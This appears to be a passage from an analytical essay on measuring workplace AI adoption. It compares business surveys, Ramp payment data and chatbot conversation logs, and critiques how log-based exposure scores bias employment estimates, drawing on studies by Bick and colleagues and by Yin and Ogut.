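| 18%, December | Whoever completes the Census form | AI in any business function, past two weeks | Equally |
| 32%, November to January 2026 | Whoever completes the Census form | AI in any business function, past two weeks | By number of employees |
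| 26% in January, about 39% a few months later | Nobody (Ramp's payment records) | Any payment for an AI product that month | Each Ramp client equally |
| 54%, November | Senior executives | Large language models that generate text | By number of employees |
| 78%, November | Senior executives | Any of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles | By number of employees |

Goldschlag describes the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen explains that it weights each firm by its number of employees. The 78% therefore estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Weighting the same executives' firms equally gives 69%. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI themselves, since a company of 1,000 people counts in full even if only one team uses AI.

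Changing one thing at a time splits the 69-point gap between the lowest and highest figures into parts. Broadening the Census question raises the estimate from 9% to 18%, although a little of that increase is growth during the year. Weighting the same answers by employment raises it to 32%, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports, because large firms use AI more and employ more people. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

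A broader definition can't explain the next step, from 32% to 54%, because the executives' 54% covers only language models while the Census question covers all AI. The final 24 points come from adding the other six technologies, so a carmaker with robots on its assembly line but no chatbots counts as a user.

By this calculation, definitions account for nearly half of the gap and employment weighting for about a fifth. The remaining third, roughly, reflects who answered and which firms took part. Taking the steps in another order would change these shares somewhat. Allen attributes most of the variation between the surveys to their units of analysis and the firms they sample. The mix of firm sizes does differ, since 38% of the executives' firms have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of all American firms. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes less than a quarter of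 the gap between 18% and 78%, and it should have closed much more if firm size were the main explanation.

Differences in what respondents know explain some of the remaining gap. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are best placed to describe their firms' use of AI, whereas the Census form may reach a junior employee. About 10 or 11% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the December rate would be only about 29%. Ignorance could explain most of the gap only if many more respondents were wrong without realising it. Executives interested in AI may also be more willing to join the Atlanta panel or to answer its AI questions, which only 1,032 executives answered.

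### Ramp's clients and the wider economy

Ramp's AI index avoids many of the problems of self-reporting by counting a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. By this measure, adoption was 48% in February 2026 and 55.9% in September.

A payment record is good evidence that a firm bought something, but Ramp's clients are a selected group. They chose to manage their spending with a financial technology company's software, so they probably buy other new software more readily too. Goldschlag argues that the index can't be informative about national trends without proper reweighting. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI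 in September 2026, but that share describes Ramp's clients. The Census figure for the end of that month was less than half as large.

The two sources also measure different things. Ramp misses firms whose staff use free chatbots or pay for subscriptions themselves, and it may miss AI bundled with other software. But it counts firms that bought one subscription and hardly used it. Ramp's rate is much higher than the Census rate even without counting free use. This suggests that Ramp's clients are unusual, though differences in definition and in who completes the Census form probably contribute to the gap.

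The choice between Ramp's index and the Census data affects estimates of growth as well as of the level of adoption. Between February and the end of September, Ramp's rate rose by 8 points and the Census rate by nearly 7, so the gap between them stayed at about 30 points. In proportional terms, however, the Census rate grew by more than a third and Ramp's by about a sixth. Forecasts of when adoption will level off would therefore differ between the two sources, and changes in Ramp's client base could also affect its trend.

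### Errors in what people report

Leaving out people who are offline has a modest effect on survey estimates of AI use among workers. If 5% of Americans are offline and none of them use AI, including them would lower the Real-Time Population Survey's estimate from 62% to about 59%. People who are online but would never join a survey panel are a larger source of uncertainty, because they may be less comfortable with chatbots than similar people who do join.

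Ling and Imas (2025) found that embarrassment leads people to under-report their AI use. If one user in ten denied it, a true adoption rate of 50% would appear as 45%. If the embarrassment fades over time, surveys can also overstate growth in use. For example, if 20% of users hid their use in August 2024 but only 10% did in May 2026, the reported rise from 45% to 62% would correspond to a true rise from 56% to 69%, which is about 4 points smaller. Linking survey answers to government registers, as researchers in Denmark have done, supplies reliable data on pay but doesn't reveal hidden AI use.

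Surveys of firms may now have the opposite bias, towards overstating AI use. Allen suggests that companies and staff had reasons to keep quiet when generative AI was new and employers worried about security, but that senior executives may now feel pressure to present AI as a way of saving money. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. That gap doesn't show that either group misreports its current use, and Allen calls for more research on the question.

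Other people use AI without knowing it. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound because someone who accepts automatic writing suggestions may not think of them as generative AI. Their questionnaire defines the term and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Familiar names make the question easier to understand, but they draw attention to tools that people open on purpose. A clerk whose scheduling software contains a model could honestly answer "no". This undercount matters little for estimates of how much time people save with chatbots, but a good deal for claims that some group of workers is untouched by AI.

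Firm surveys also rely on one person to answer for many. Early surveys of workplace AI found that some employees used it without their managers' knowledge or approval. Bonney and colleagues find that workers can use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and that workers in firms that have adopted it may not use it. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives now report high adoption. That argument is weaker for the Census survey, where reported adoption is low.

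Owners of small firms seem to overlook, or choose not to count, a fair amount of AI use. If 20% of workers in very small firms used AI, and use were spread evenly, about half of all three-person firms would have at least one user. The Census rate for firms with one to four employees averaged 23% in the surveys up to early October 2026. The expected rate should be lower than half, because some of these firms have only one or two employees and users probably cluster in particular firms. But 20% is a cautious assumption, since 45% of all workers say they use generative AI for their jobs. Many owners may take the question to be about tools the business has adopted, and so leave out an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot.

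## What conversation shares say about tasks and jobs

Companies usually publish their conversation logs as shares, such as the percentage of chats that concern editing or programming. A task's share depends on how many of the workers who do it use AI for it, how common the task is, and how much chatting it takes. A large share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most workers who do the task now use AI for it. When researchers ask workers directly which tasks they use AI for, they get a very different list.

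### How a chat share comes about

Bick and colleagues treat the number of chats about a task as the product of three quantities:

chats about a task = ω × a × n

Here ω is the task's share of all work and a is its adoption rate, as in the productivity model described earlier. The variable n is the number of chats people need each time AI helps them with the task. Dividing by the total number of chats gives the task's chat share.

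Suppose task A makes up 10% of work, 20% of the workers doing it use AI, and each use takes five chats. Task B makes up 20% of work, 40% of the workers doing it use AI, and each use takes one chat. Out of every 1,000 pieces of work, AI helps with 20 of the 100 that are task A, producing 100 chats, and with 80 of the 200 that are task B, producing 80 chats. Task A therefore gets 25% more chats than task B, although its adoption rate is half as high and AI helps with only a quarter as many pieces of work.

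Trends can mislead for the same reason. If a better model finished task A in two chats instead of five, chats about task A would fall from 100 to 40 even though just as many people used AI for it. Bick and colleagues expect differences in n to matter most in OpenAI's data, which counts single messages.

An analyst who knows how much time people spend on each task can remove ω. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) made this comparison for about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork products but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Gathering data made up 11.5% of sessions and 28.6% of time. Per hour of work, data analysis produced about three times as many sessions as data gathering. This correction leaves a × n, so the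 ratio could mean that three times as many researchers use Claude for analysis, that analysis takes three times as many sessions, or a mixture of the two.

### From chat shares to productivity

Chat shares can contribute to an estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy, but only with two additions. If every task takes the same number of chats, Bick and colleagues show that

economy-wide gain = overall adoption rate × sum over tasks of (chat share × gain per task)

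The sum is the average gain on work that people do with AI. Multiplying it by the overall adoption rate, the share of all work done with AI, gives the average gain across all work.

In the example above, suppose that people use AI only for tasks A and B, and that it raises output by 50% on A and 10% on B. AI helps with 100 of the 1,000 pieces of work, so the overall adoption rate is 10%. The true gain is 20 × 0.5 plus 80 × 0.1, or 18 pieces of work in every 1,000, which is 1.8%. An analyst working from the chats would give task A a weight of 56% and task B 44%, and would estimate a gain of 3.2%. The error comes entirely from assuming that both tasks take the same number of chats per piece of work.

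The overall adoption rate in this formula is the share of work done with AI. Although 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, most of them use it for only some of their tasks. Bick and colleagues' distribution of task adoption rates implies that AI helps with roughly a fifth of the tasks workers report doing. Using 45% in the formula would therefore more than double the estimated gain.

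The gain per task is harder to measure, because it depends on who is using the AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of American adults who use AI at work said a task AI is well suited to takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may be exaggerating, or they may have better tools and more practice. Either way, an estimate that combines the gains of expert users with the adoption rate of the whole workforce will be too high. Anthropic's researchers have also tried to estimate time savings from the content of chats. Bick and colleagues point out that the resulting economy-wide figure assumes everyone adopts AI for the tasks it can help with, so it does not measure the gains so far.

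### The survey's list and the companies' lists

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, using the 332 work activities in O\*NET. In the survey, a task's share is the number of workers who reported using AI for it, divided by the sum of those numbers across all tasks. A worker who edits 20 documents a day with AI therefore counts the same as one who edits one a month.

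The survey shares correlate with OpenAI's chat shares at 0.11, with Anthropic's at 0.34 and with Microsoft's at 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The companies' shares also correlate weakly with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

A few very large categories cause much of the disagreement. The ten largest tasks account for 46% of chats in Anthropic's data, 53% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's, but only 22% of the use that workers report. A single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company. Rank correlations, which reduce the influence of extreme values, are much higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the companies and 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies. The sources therefore agree somewhat on which tasks are common, and disagree most about the size of the largest ones.

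| Task | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems and software | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

### Chats without a job title

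Bick and colleagues favour an explanation based on how O\*NET describes work. Its tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose in a particular job. Lawyers edit all the time, but O\*NET treats their editing as part of drafting legal documents. It lists editing as a separate task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A classifier given a lawyer's request to tighten a paragraph, but not the sender's occupation, will probably label it "Edit written materials or documents".

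Similarly, one of the main tasks O\*NET lists for economics professors is to research topics in their area of expertise. If a professor asks a chatbot to help analyse research data, the chat belongs under that task. A classifier may instead assign the chat to the task of analysing data to identify trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

Some classifiers have instructions that encourage such matches. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched WildChat conversations to O\*NET tasks by giving a model a brief summary of each chat and three candidate tasks. The model was instructed to keep any task that shared a core skill with the chat, even if the subject differed. The instructions included the example of a chat about calculating an equilibrium constant, which should match a task about calculating amounts of chemicals. This rule is sensible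 when the summary is short, but it allows a student's homework to count as a job task.

Bick and colleagues support their explanation with the pattern of the errors. Among tasks with a larger share in the chats than in the survey, the top five account for 87% to 97% of the squared difference. Among tasks with a smaller share, the top five account for only 53% to 55%. One would expect this if a few generic categories drew chats away from many specific ones. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because no task has more than 4.1% of use in the survey. A task therefore can't fall short by more than 4.1 points, but it can exceed its survey share by 15 or 20.

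The size of the editing gap is more persuasive. If the survey's figure of 0.1% were right and the classifier had made no mistakes, the chat formula would imply that editing takes at least 100 times as many messages per user as the average AI-assisted task, which is hard to believe. But some of the gap may come from the survey, which shows workers only the ten most important tasks in their occupation and so misses editing when it ranks lower.

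Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all classified chats without knowing the user's job, so that alone doesn't explain why each has a different generic task at the top of its list. The classifiers may be partly responsible, since *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude, Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini. The products also attract different requests. Microsoft's data include personal use, so its large category for gathering information probably contains many ordinary web searches.

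These errors become more serious when analysts convert tasks into occupations. Anthropic's published method divides a task's chats equally among the occupations that list it, regardless of how many people each employs. Applied to OpenAI's data, this kind of conversion would assign 15% of use to occupations with 2.4% of workers, and none of it to the lawyers and professors who sent many of those messages. Several employment studies have used occupation shares built from chats to measure exposure to AI.

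### What changes when the job is known

OpenAI has data that partly solve this problem. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages that Americans sent from their individual ChatGPT accounts. These users had stated their job when they signed up for a ChatGPT Business account. The study covers eight groups of mostly office occupations, including engineering, sales, law and design.

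Chin and Richmond classified 61.5% of messages as generic, meaning the task is common to most of the groups. Another 21.8% matched the user's own occupation, and 16.8% matched a different one. They decided by hand to treat some widely shared activities as generic, including editing written materials. If these proportions are typical, most work messages contain little information about the sender's job, and assigning all of them to occupations is largely guesswork.

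Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks. Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be broadening people's roles, as when a salesperson explores customer data without waiting for an analyst. That may be happening, but incomplete lists of each occupation's tasks would produce the same result. Calculating financial data was one of the three most common finance tasks in each of the seven non-finance groups, and salespeople were calculating prices and commissions long before chatbots. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

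When nobody has recorded the user's job, a classifier can try to infer it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used a model that first read all of a person's conversations and wrote a short profile, with guidelines for classifying them. The model then classified each conversation separately. The profile would make a professor's request for data analysis easier to classify, for example. The method will work less well for occasional users, who have few conversations for the model to read, and it could mistake a keen hobbyist for a professional.

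Bick and colleagues instead suggest classifying chats by basic activities, such as writing and looking things up, and no longer forcing them into job-specific tasks. In their earlier survey waves, writing was the most common use of AI, which is consistent with OpenAI's logs.

### Broader categories and other causes

If the disagreement came only from confusion between similar tasks, combining those tasks should remove it. O\*NET groups its 332 activities into 37 broader ones, and those into nine.

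| Correlation between | 332 tasks | 37 tasks | 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's data agree almost perfectly on nine categories, so much of their disagreement over detailed tasks looks like classification noise. Their correlation with the survey also rises, but only to a little under 0.6. Microsoft's data differ from all the others at every level of detail. With only nine categories, one unusual value can change a correlation a lot, so small differences in the last column don't mean much.

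Bick and colleagues can't determine how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in who uses each product. A platform's users may differ from the workforce as a whole in their jobs, the tasks they do within those jobs, or their rates of AI adoption. The company data also leave out employer accounts and are older than the survey, which ran from August 2025 to May 2026. The Anthropic data date from March 2025 or earlier, and Microsoft's from 2024.

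The companies also label chats differently. OpenAI gives each message one task, while Microsoft's researchers divide a conversation among all the tasks it matches. This choice affects many chats, since Counts and colleagues found that most conversations in Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot involved more than one of the 332 activities. Anthropic publishes its figures for narrower task descriptions, so Bick and colleagues had to convert them, splitting a task's share equally wherever it matched several activities. The equal split is a guess that adds some noise.

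### Managers in the Anthropic Economic Index Survey

Anthropic can compare people's jobs with their chats directly. In April 2026 it launched the Economic Index Survey, a monthly survey conducted by an AI interviewing tool. Anthropic (2026) explained that usage data and labour statistics do not capture how people experience the changes AI brings. The company invites a random sample of Claude users and links their answers to up to 20 of each person's sessions. The first linked sample is the group of about 9,700 respondents described earlier, with sessions from mid-May to early June.

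Managers make up 23% of these respondents, compared with 7% of American employment, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Estimating the occupations of Claude's users from the tasks in their chats would therefore make managers seem rare, although they are one of the largest groups in the survey.

Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than managing. This fits with many respondents naming judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. But a classifier without information about the user's job would create a similar gap by labelling a manager's staffing plan as document preparation. Managers may also have been more willing to answer the survey, or may each have fewer sessions than programmers do. The figures also don't show that AI has little effect on management, because a manager who uses Claude to write reports may need fewer staff to write them.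 In Bick and colleagues' survey, directing an organisation's operations was the largest single use of AI, yet it barely appears in any company's logs.

By contrast, the 30% share of respondents in computing and mathematical occupations is close to those occupations' share of Claude use. Code is easy to recognise whoever wrote it, so classifying it depends less on knowing the user's job title. The match could still be partly a coincidence, if programmers' non-coding requests happen to balance the code that people in other jobs ask for.

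The survey also has selection problems, since only 12% of the linked respondents are women. The share of sessions that were automated, with Claude completing a task with little input, was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. If women made up half the sample, the average automated share would probably be about 3 points lower.

Selection also complicates the survey's most encouraging finding, that people who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Anthropic found that the pattern held after accounting for how long people had used Claude, which it treats as a rough measure of enthusiasm, but it can't rule out that enthusiasts both delegate more and are more optimistic. The survey would also tend to miss people who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude for work, because they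 might well have fewer than the five sessions needed to be in the sample.

### Behaviour and memory

Logs have one clear advantage over these surveys, because they record what people typed rather than what people remember and are willing to report. They are usually the better source on how often, or at what time of day, people use a chatbot.

Poor memory doesn't explain the disagreement over tasks very well, though. The adoption rates of individual tasks in the November 2025 survey correlate at 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the other three waves. That is higher than expected if people were answering carelessly, although a consistent bias would also be stable. More importantly, a lawyer who reports using AI to draft legal documents hasn't forgotten that the work included editing. The survey and the log can both describe the same work accurately but put it in different categories, and the log's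 category is a model's interpretation of the lawyer's words.

Logs also lack much of what people want to know about AI's effect on work. Chin and Richmond note, for example, that the messages in their data don't show whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved or whether the person could have done the task without AI. When Anthropic introduced its interviewing tool, it wrote that "we need to ask people directly" to learn how they use Claude's outputs.

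How often scientists use AI for a task can differ from how much the task matters. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of the research sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but 528 scientists whom Anthropic surveyed ranked it first in importance for research results, as EconoTimes reported. Anthropic suggests that some of this work may be hidden in sessions with other labels. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan, so they knew that the users were scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but when scientists explored research directions, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. One such message could shape a project for years, yet in a message count it counts the same as a request to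 shorten an abstract.

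## Employment estimates built on conversation logs

Economists use logs of the tasks people bring to chatbots to estimate AI's effect on jobs. They first use the logs to give each occupation an exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI could do or already does. They then check whether employment has changed more in occupations with high scores than in those with low ones. If the logs over-represent some occupations, this biases the scores and therefore the estimated effect on jobs.

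### Anthropic's exposure score

In March 2026, Anthropic published Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI*, which scores occupations based partly on how people use Claude. The scores start from ratings of job tasks that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors produced in 2023. A task rates 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it is feasible according to these ratings and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, based on data from August and November 2025. Tasks that people hand over completely to Claude count in full, while tasks they do together with Claude count half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

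Suppose a clerk spends half the day on data entry that Claude's users automate, a fifth on letters that they draft with Claude's help, and the rest on phone calls that never appear in the logs. The clerk's score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Computing occupations as a group score 33%, although the ratings suggest that AI could speed up 94% of their work. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

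A job scores zero when few people ask Claude for help with its tasks, even if some of its workers use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey of late 2024, 9.6% of food preparation workers had used generative AI at work. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which is rated as feasible but which they haven't seen Claude do. Doctors may not use AI for this, or they may use a tool built into their medical records system, and that use might not appear in Claude's logs.

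Massenkoff and McCrory compared their coverage scores with the job growth that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for each occupation between 2024 and 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of coverage. The capability ratings alone showed no such relationship, so the finding depends on the usage logs, and therefore on who uses Claude. It also concerns forecast rather than actual job growth, and they note that the government's projections have added little to a simple extrapolation of past trends.

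Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce hasn't clearly risen faster than among workers with an exposure score of zero, although the analysis could miss a gap smaller than about 1 percentage point. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that is barely statistically significant but fits with findings from payroll records. The most exposed workers already differed greatly from those with a score of zero before ChatGPT. They earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the others.

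Massenkoff and McCrory tried many other cut-offs and weights and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports their choice of cut-offs, but every version used Claude's logs, so this approach could not detect an error caused by the mix of people who use Claude.

### Which occupations appear in Claude's logs

Yin and Ogut measure that mix with a simple ratio, which they call ψ (psi):

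ψ = occupation's share of conversations ÷ its share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation's share of conversations in the log equals its share of jobs. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of American jobs, so their ratio is 32 ÷ 3.4, or 9.4. Food preparation and serving occupations account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, so their ratio is 0.08.

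| Occupational group | Share of jobs | Consumer Claude, February 2026 | Ratio | Enterprise API, February 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 3.4% | 32% | 9.4 | 52% | 15 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Science and social science | 0.9% | 6.3% | 7.0 | 4.4% | 4.9 |
| Education | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
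| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Transport and moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The enterprise column covers requests that companies' software sends to Claude. Both columns sort conversations by task rather than by the user's job, so they share the bias towards generic tasks that Bick and colleagues documented. Yin and Ogut report that the ratio varies by a factor of 72 across all 22 occupational groups, but in their own figures computing and food preparation differ by a factor of about 118.

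Whether a high ratio is an error depends on what causes it. Scott Wallsten's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*, published by the Technology Policy Institute, uses the same ratio to measure how heavily each occupation uses AI for its size. Using American data from August 2025, Wallsten finds a ratio of 12.3 for writers and media workers and 0.01 for people who serve food and drink. The ratio for computing is only 3.3, which Wallsten thinks reflects programmers' preference for specialised coding tools. But the ratio also depends on computing's share of employment, which the calculation puts at 7.7%. A share of 3.4% would raise the ratio to 7.6.

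Both readings are partly right because the ratio combines several things. Programmers use AI more than cooks do. In the late 2024 survey, 55% of computing workers had used generative AI at work, nearly six times the rate in food preparation. Daily use was 18 times as common among computing workers, although the food preparation figure is based on about two people. The rest of the 118-fold gap would come from how many chats each user has, how popular Claude is with programmers compared with other products, and how the classifier labels the chats. Only some of that is selection bias. Removing the whole ratio would also remove a real difference in how much people use AI.

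### The error model

Yin and Ogut write the score from a platform as

score = ψ × true exposure + task-selection error + noise

True exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or assist with at comparable quality. The task-selection error arises because the tasks people bring to a chatbot differ from the tasks they do in their jobs. If true exposure were 0.6 in computing and 0.2 in food preparation, the ratios above would, with no other error, give scores of about 5.6 and 0.016. A threefold difference in exposure would then look like a 350-fold one.

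This is different from ordinary measurement error, in which a score is too high for some occupations and too low for others at random. Here the score is too high in the occupations where exposure is already high. If β is the true effect of exposure on employment, a regression on a very large amount of data would give

estimated effect = β × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

where λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the part of the score unrelated to it. When there is no unrelated part, the formula reduces to β ÷ λ. A platform that doubles the differences between occupations would then halve the estimated effect, and one that halves them would double it.

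As Meng's identity implies, collecting more conversations reduces the noise but does not change ψ or λ, so the estimate converges to a value specific to the platform.

The mix of users also changes over time. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking in Anthropic's published data. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this to product launches, especially Claude Code in March 2025, but their evidence is inconsistent. In the main text, computing's share of conversations rises from 28% in December 2024 to 36% in August 2025, but in an appendix table it peaks at 40% in February 2025, before the launch.

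### Ten scores in one regression

To find out how much the choice of log matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten versions of the score. They used the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey, for 2015 to 2024. Their panel has 13.1 million person-years (one person surveyed in one year) and covers 553 occupations. The difference-in-differences regression compares the change in employment after 2022 in high-scoring occupations with the change in low-scoring ones, adjusting for occupation, state, year, age, sex, education and family circumstances.

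Each estimate is the change in the employment rate associated with a score one standard deviation higher. Three versions of the score are composites based on the Massenkoff and McCrory score, which combines capability ratings with Claude data. Five are plain shares of Claude conversations, and two use the applicability score that Tomlinson and colleagues built from Copilot.

| Score | Change in employment, percentage points | Without 2020 and 2021 |
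|---|---|---|
| Composite, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Composite with February 2026 data | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Composite, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Consumer Claude share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude share, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Consumer Claude share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Enterprise API share, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| Enterprise API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
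| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

The paper's headline result is that these estimates differ by a factor of 1.9 (0.222 divided by 0.116). That comparison covers only eight of the ten scores, leaving out the two that were reweighted. With all ten, the factor is 22. The narrower comparison is fairer because reweighting changes what a score means.

The estimates are also imprecise, which makes a factor of 1.9 less striking. Yin and Ogut report that they can reject the hypothesis that the estimates share a common value for wages and labour force participation, but only "nearly so" for employment. Their margins of error also assume that the errors for two people in different states are unrelated, even if both are programmers. When the researchers allowed errors to be related within 22 broad occupational groups, none of the nine estimates they checked was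 statistically significant. They regard that test as too conservative for so few groups.

The samples also differ somewhat. Matching the composite and Copilot scores to the survey requires converting between occupation codes, which drops some workers, and the samples range from 8.6 million to 12.3 million person-years. Some of the difference between scores therefore comes from differences in which workers are included.

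Newer Claude data also move the estimates in opposite directions, depending on how the score is built. With plain conversation shares, the estimated fall in employment grows from 0.116 points to 0.222. When Yin and Ogut put the same series of releases into the composite, the fall shrinks from 0.113 points to 0.083. This supports their main argument that a log-based score is not a fixed property of an occupation, whatever the true effect of AI may be.

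### The pandemic years

Dropping 2020 and 2021 changes the results more than switching platforms does. The estimate for the published composite shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003. A likely reason is that, in Massenkoff and McCrory's data, unemployment rose much more during the pandemic among workers with low AI exposure, who are more likely to work in person. Exposed workers therefore did unusually well by comparison in two of the years that serve as the "before" period. The gap closed as restaurants and shops rehired, and a regression whose "after" period starts in 2023 would show this as a loss for exposed occupations.

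Yin and Ogut argue that the pandemic doesn't explain the differences between scores, and report that the largest estimate is still 1.8 times the smallest when the two pandemic years are excluded. The figures in their appendix don't match that ratio. Without those years, the estimates for the eight unreweighted scores range from −0.001 to −0.162, a factor of more than 100.

A difference-in-differences estimate measures the effect of AI only if employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. The usual check is whether the two groups moved in parallel before 2022, and the paper reports conflicting results. In the main results, all seven scores tested pass. In the robustness section, six of ten fail. In the appendix, six of seven fail, and only the reweighted composite passes. The six failures in the robustness section and the appendix may be the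 same, but they contradict the main results.

As Yin and Ogut point out, they don't need parallel trends to show that the estimates depend on the score. But if the trends already differed, none of the ten estimates is a good measure of AI's effect on employment, and neither is a range built from two of them.

### Consumer and enterprise data

The paper's abstract reports that consumer and enterprise data from the same vendor give estimates of opposite sign, yet all ten estimates above are negative, including the two for the enterprise API. Both are correct because they use different scores. The two enterprise estimates above use plain shares of conversations, while the positive estimates appear when Yin and Ogut calculate the composite score from enterprise data.

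| Claude data in the composite | Consumer | Enterprise | Consumer, without 2020 and 2021 | Enterprise, without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

None of the positive enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and two of the three negative consumer estimates are significant only at the 10% level. When the pandemic years are excluded, the enterprise estimates become negative and the consumer estimates positive in August and November, and the two have the same sign in February. The difference in sign between enterprise and consumer estimates is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on employment.

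Yin and Ogut conclude that the user base must explain the difference, because the model, the classifier and the ratings are the same for both kinds of data. But enterprise traffic also differs in content. A program that sorts insurance claims sends thousands of similar requests with little background, and a classifier may label them less accurately than a conversation in which someone explains their problem. Companies also tend to use the API to automate whole tasks. Because the two datasets differ in users, tasks and probably classification errors, comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

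The choice of score can matter even more for small groups of workers. For people with disabilities, the consumer Claude share from February 2026 gives a statistically significant fall in employment of 0.52 points, while the published composite gives an insignificant rise of 0.15. The paper's text has these two signs reversed, but it is still true that someone studying disability and AI could reach either conclusion depending on the score they chose.

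### What reweighting does to a score

Yin and Ogut correct for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by its ratio ψ. In their regression, this shrinks the estimate for the composite by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the estimate for Copilot by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. They attribute these reductions to an unrepresentative user base. They argue that the Copilot estimate shrinks less because Copilot's users are more like the workforce as a whole.

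The correction works under their error model, where the score equals ψ times true exposure per worker, so dividing by ψ recovers true exposure. But the scores in the regression are built differently. A plain conversation share is, by definition, ψ times the occupation's share of employment, so dividing it by ψ leaves only the employment share, which doesn't measure anything about AI. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this for plain shares.

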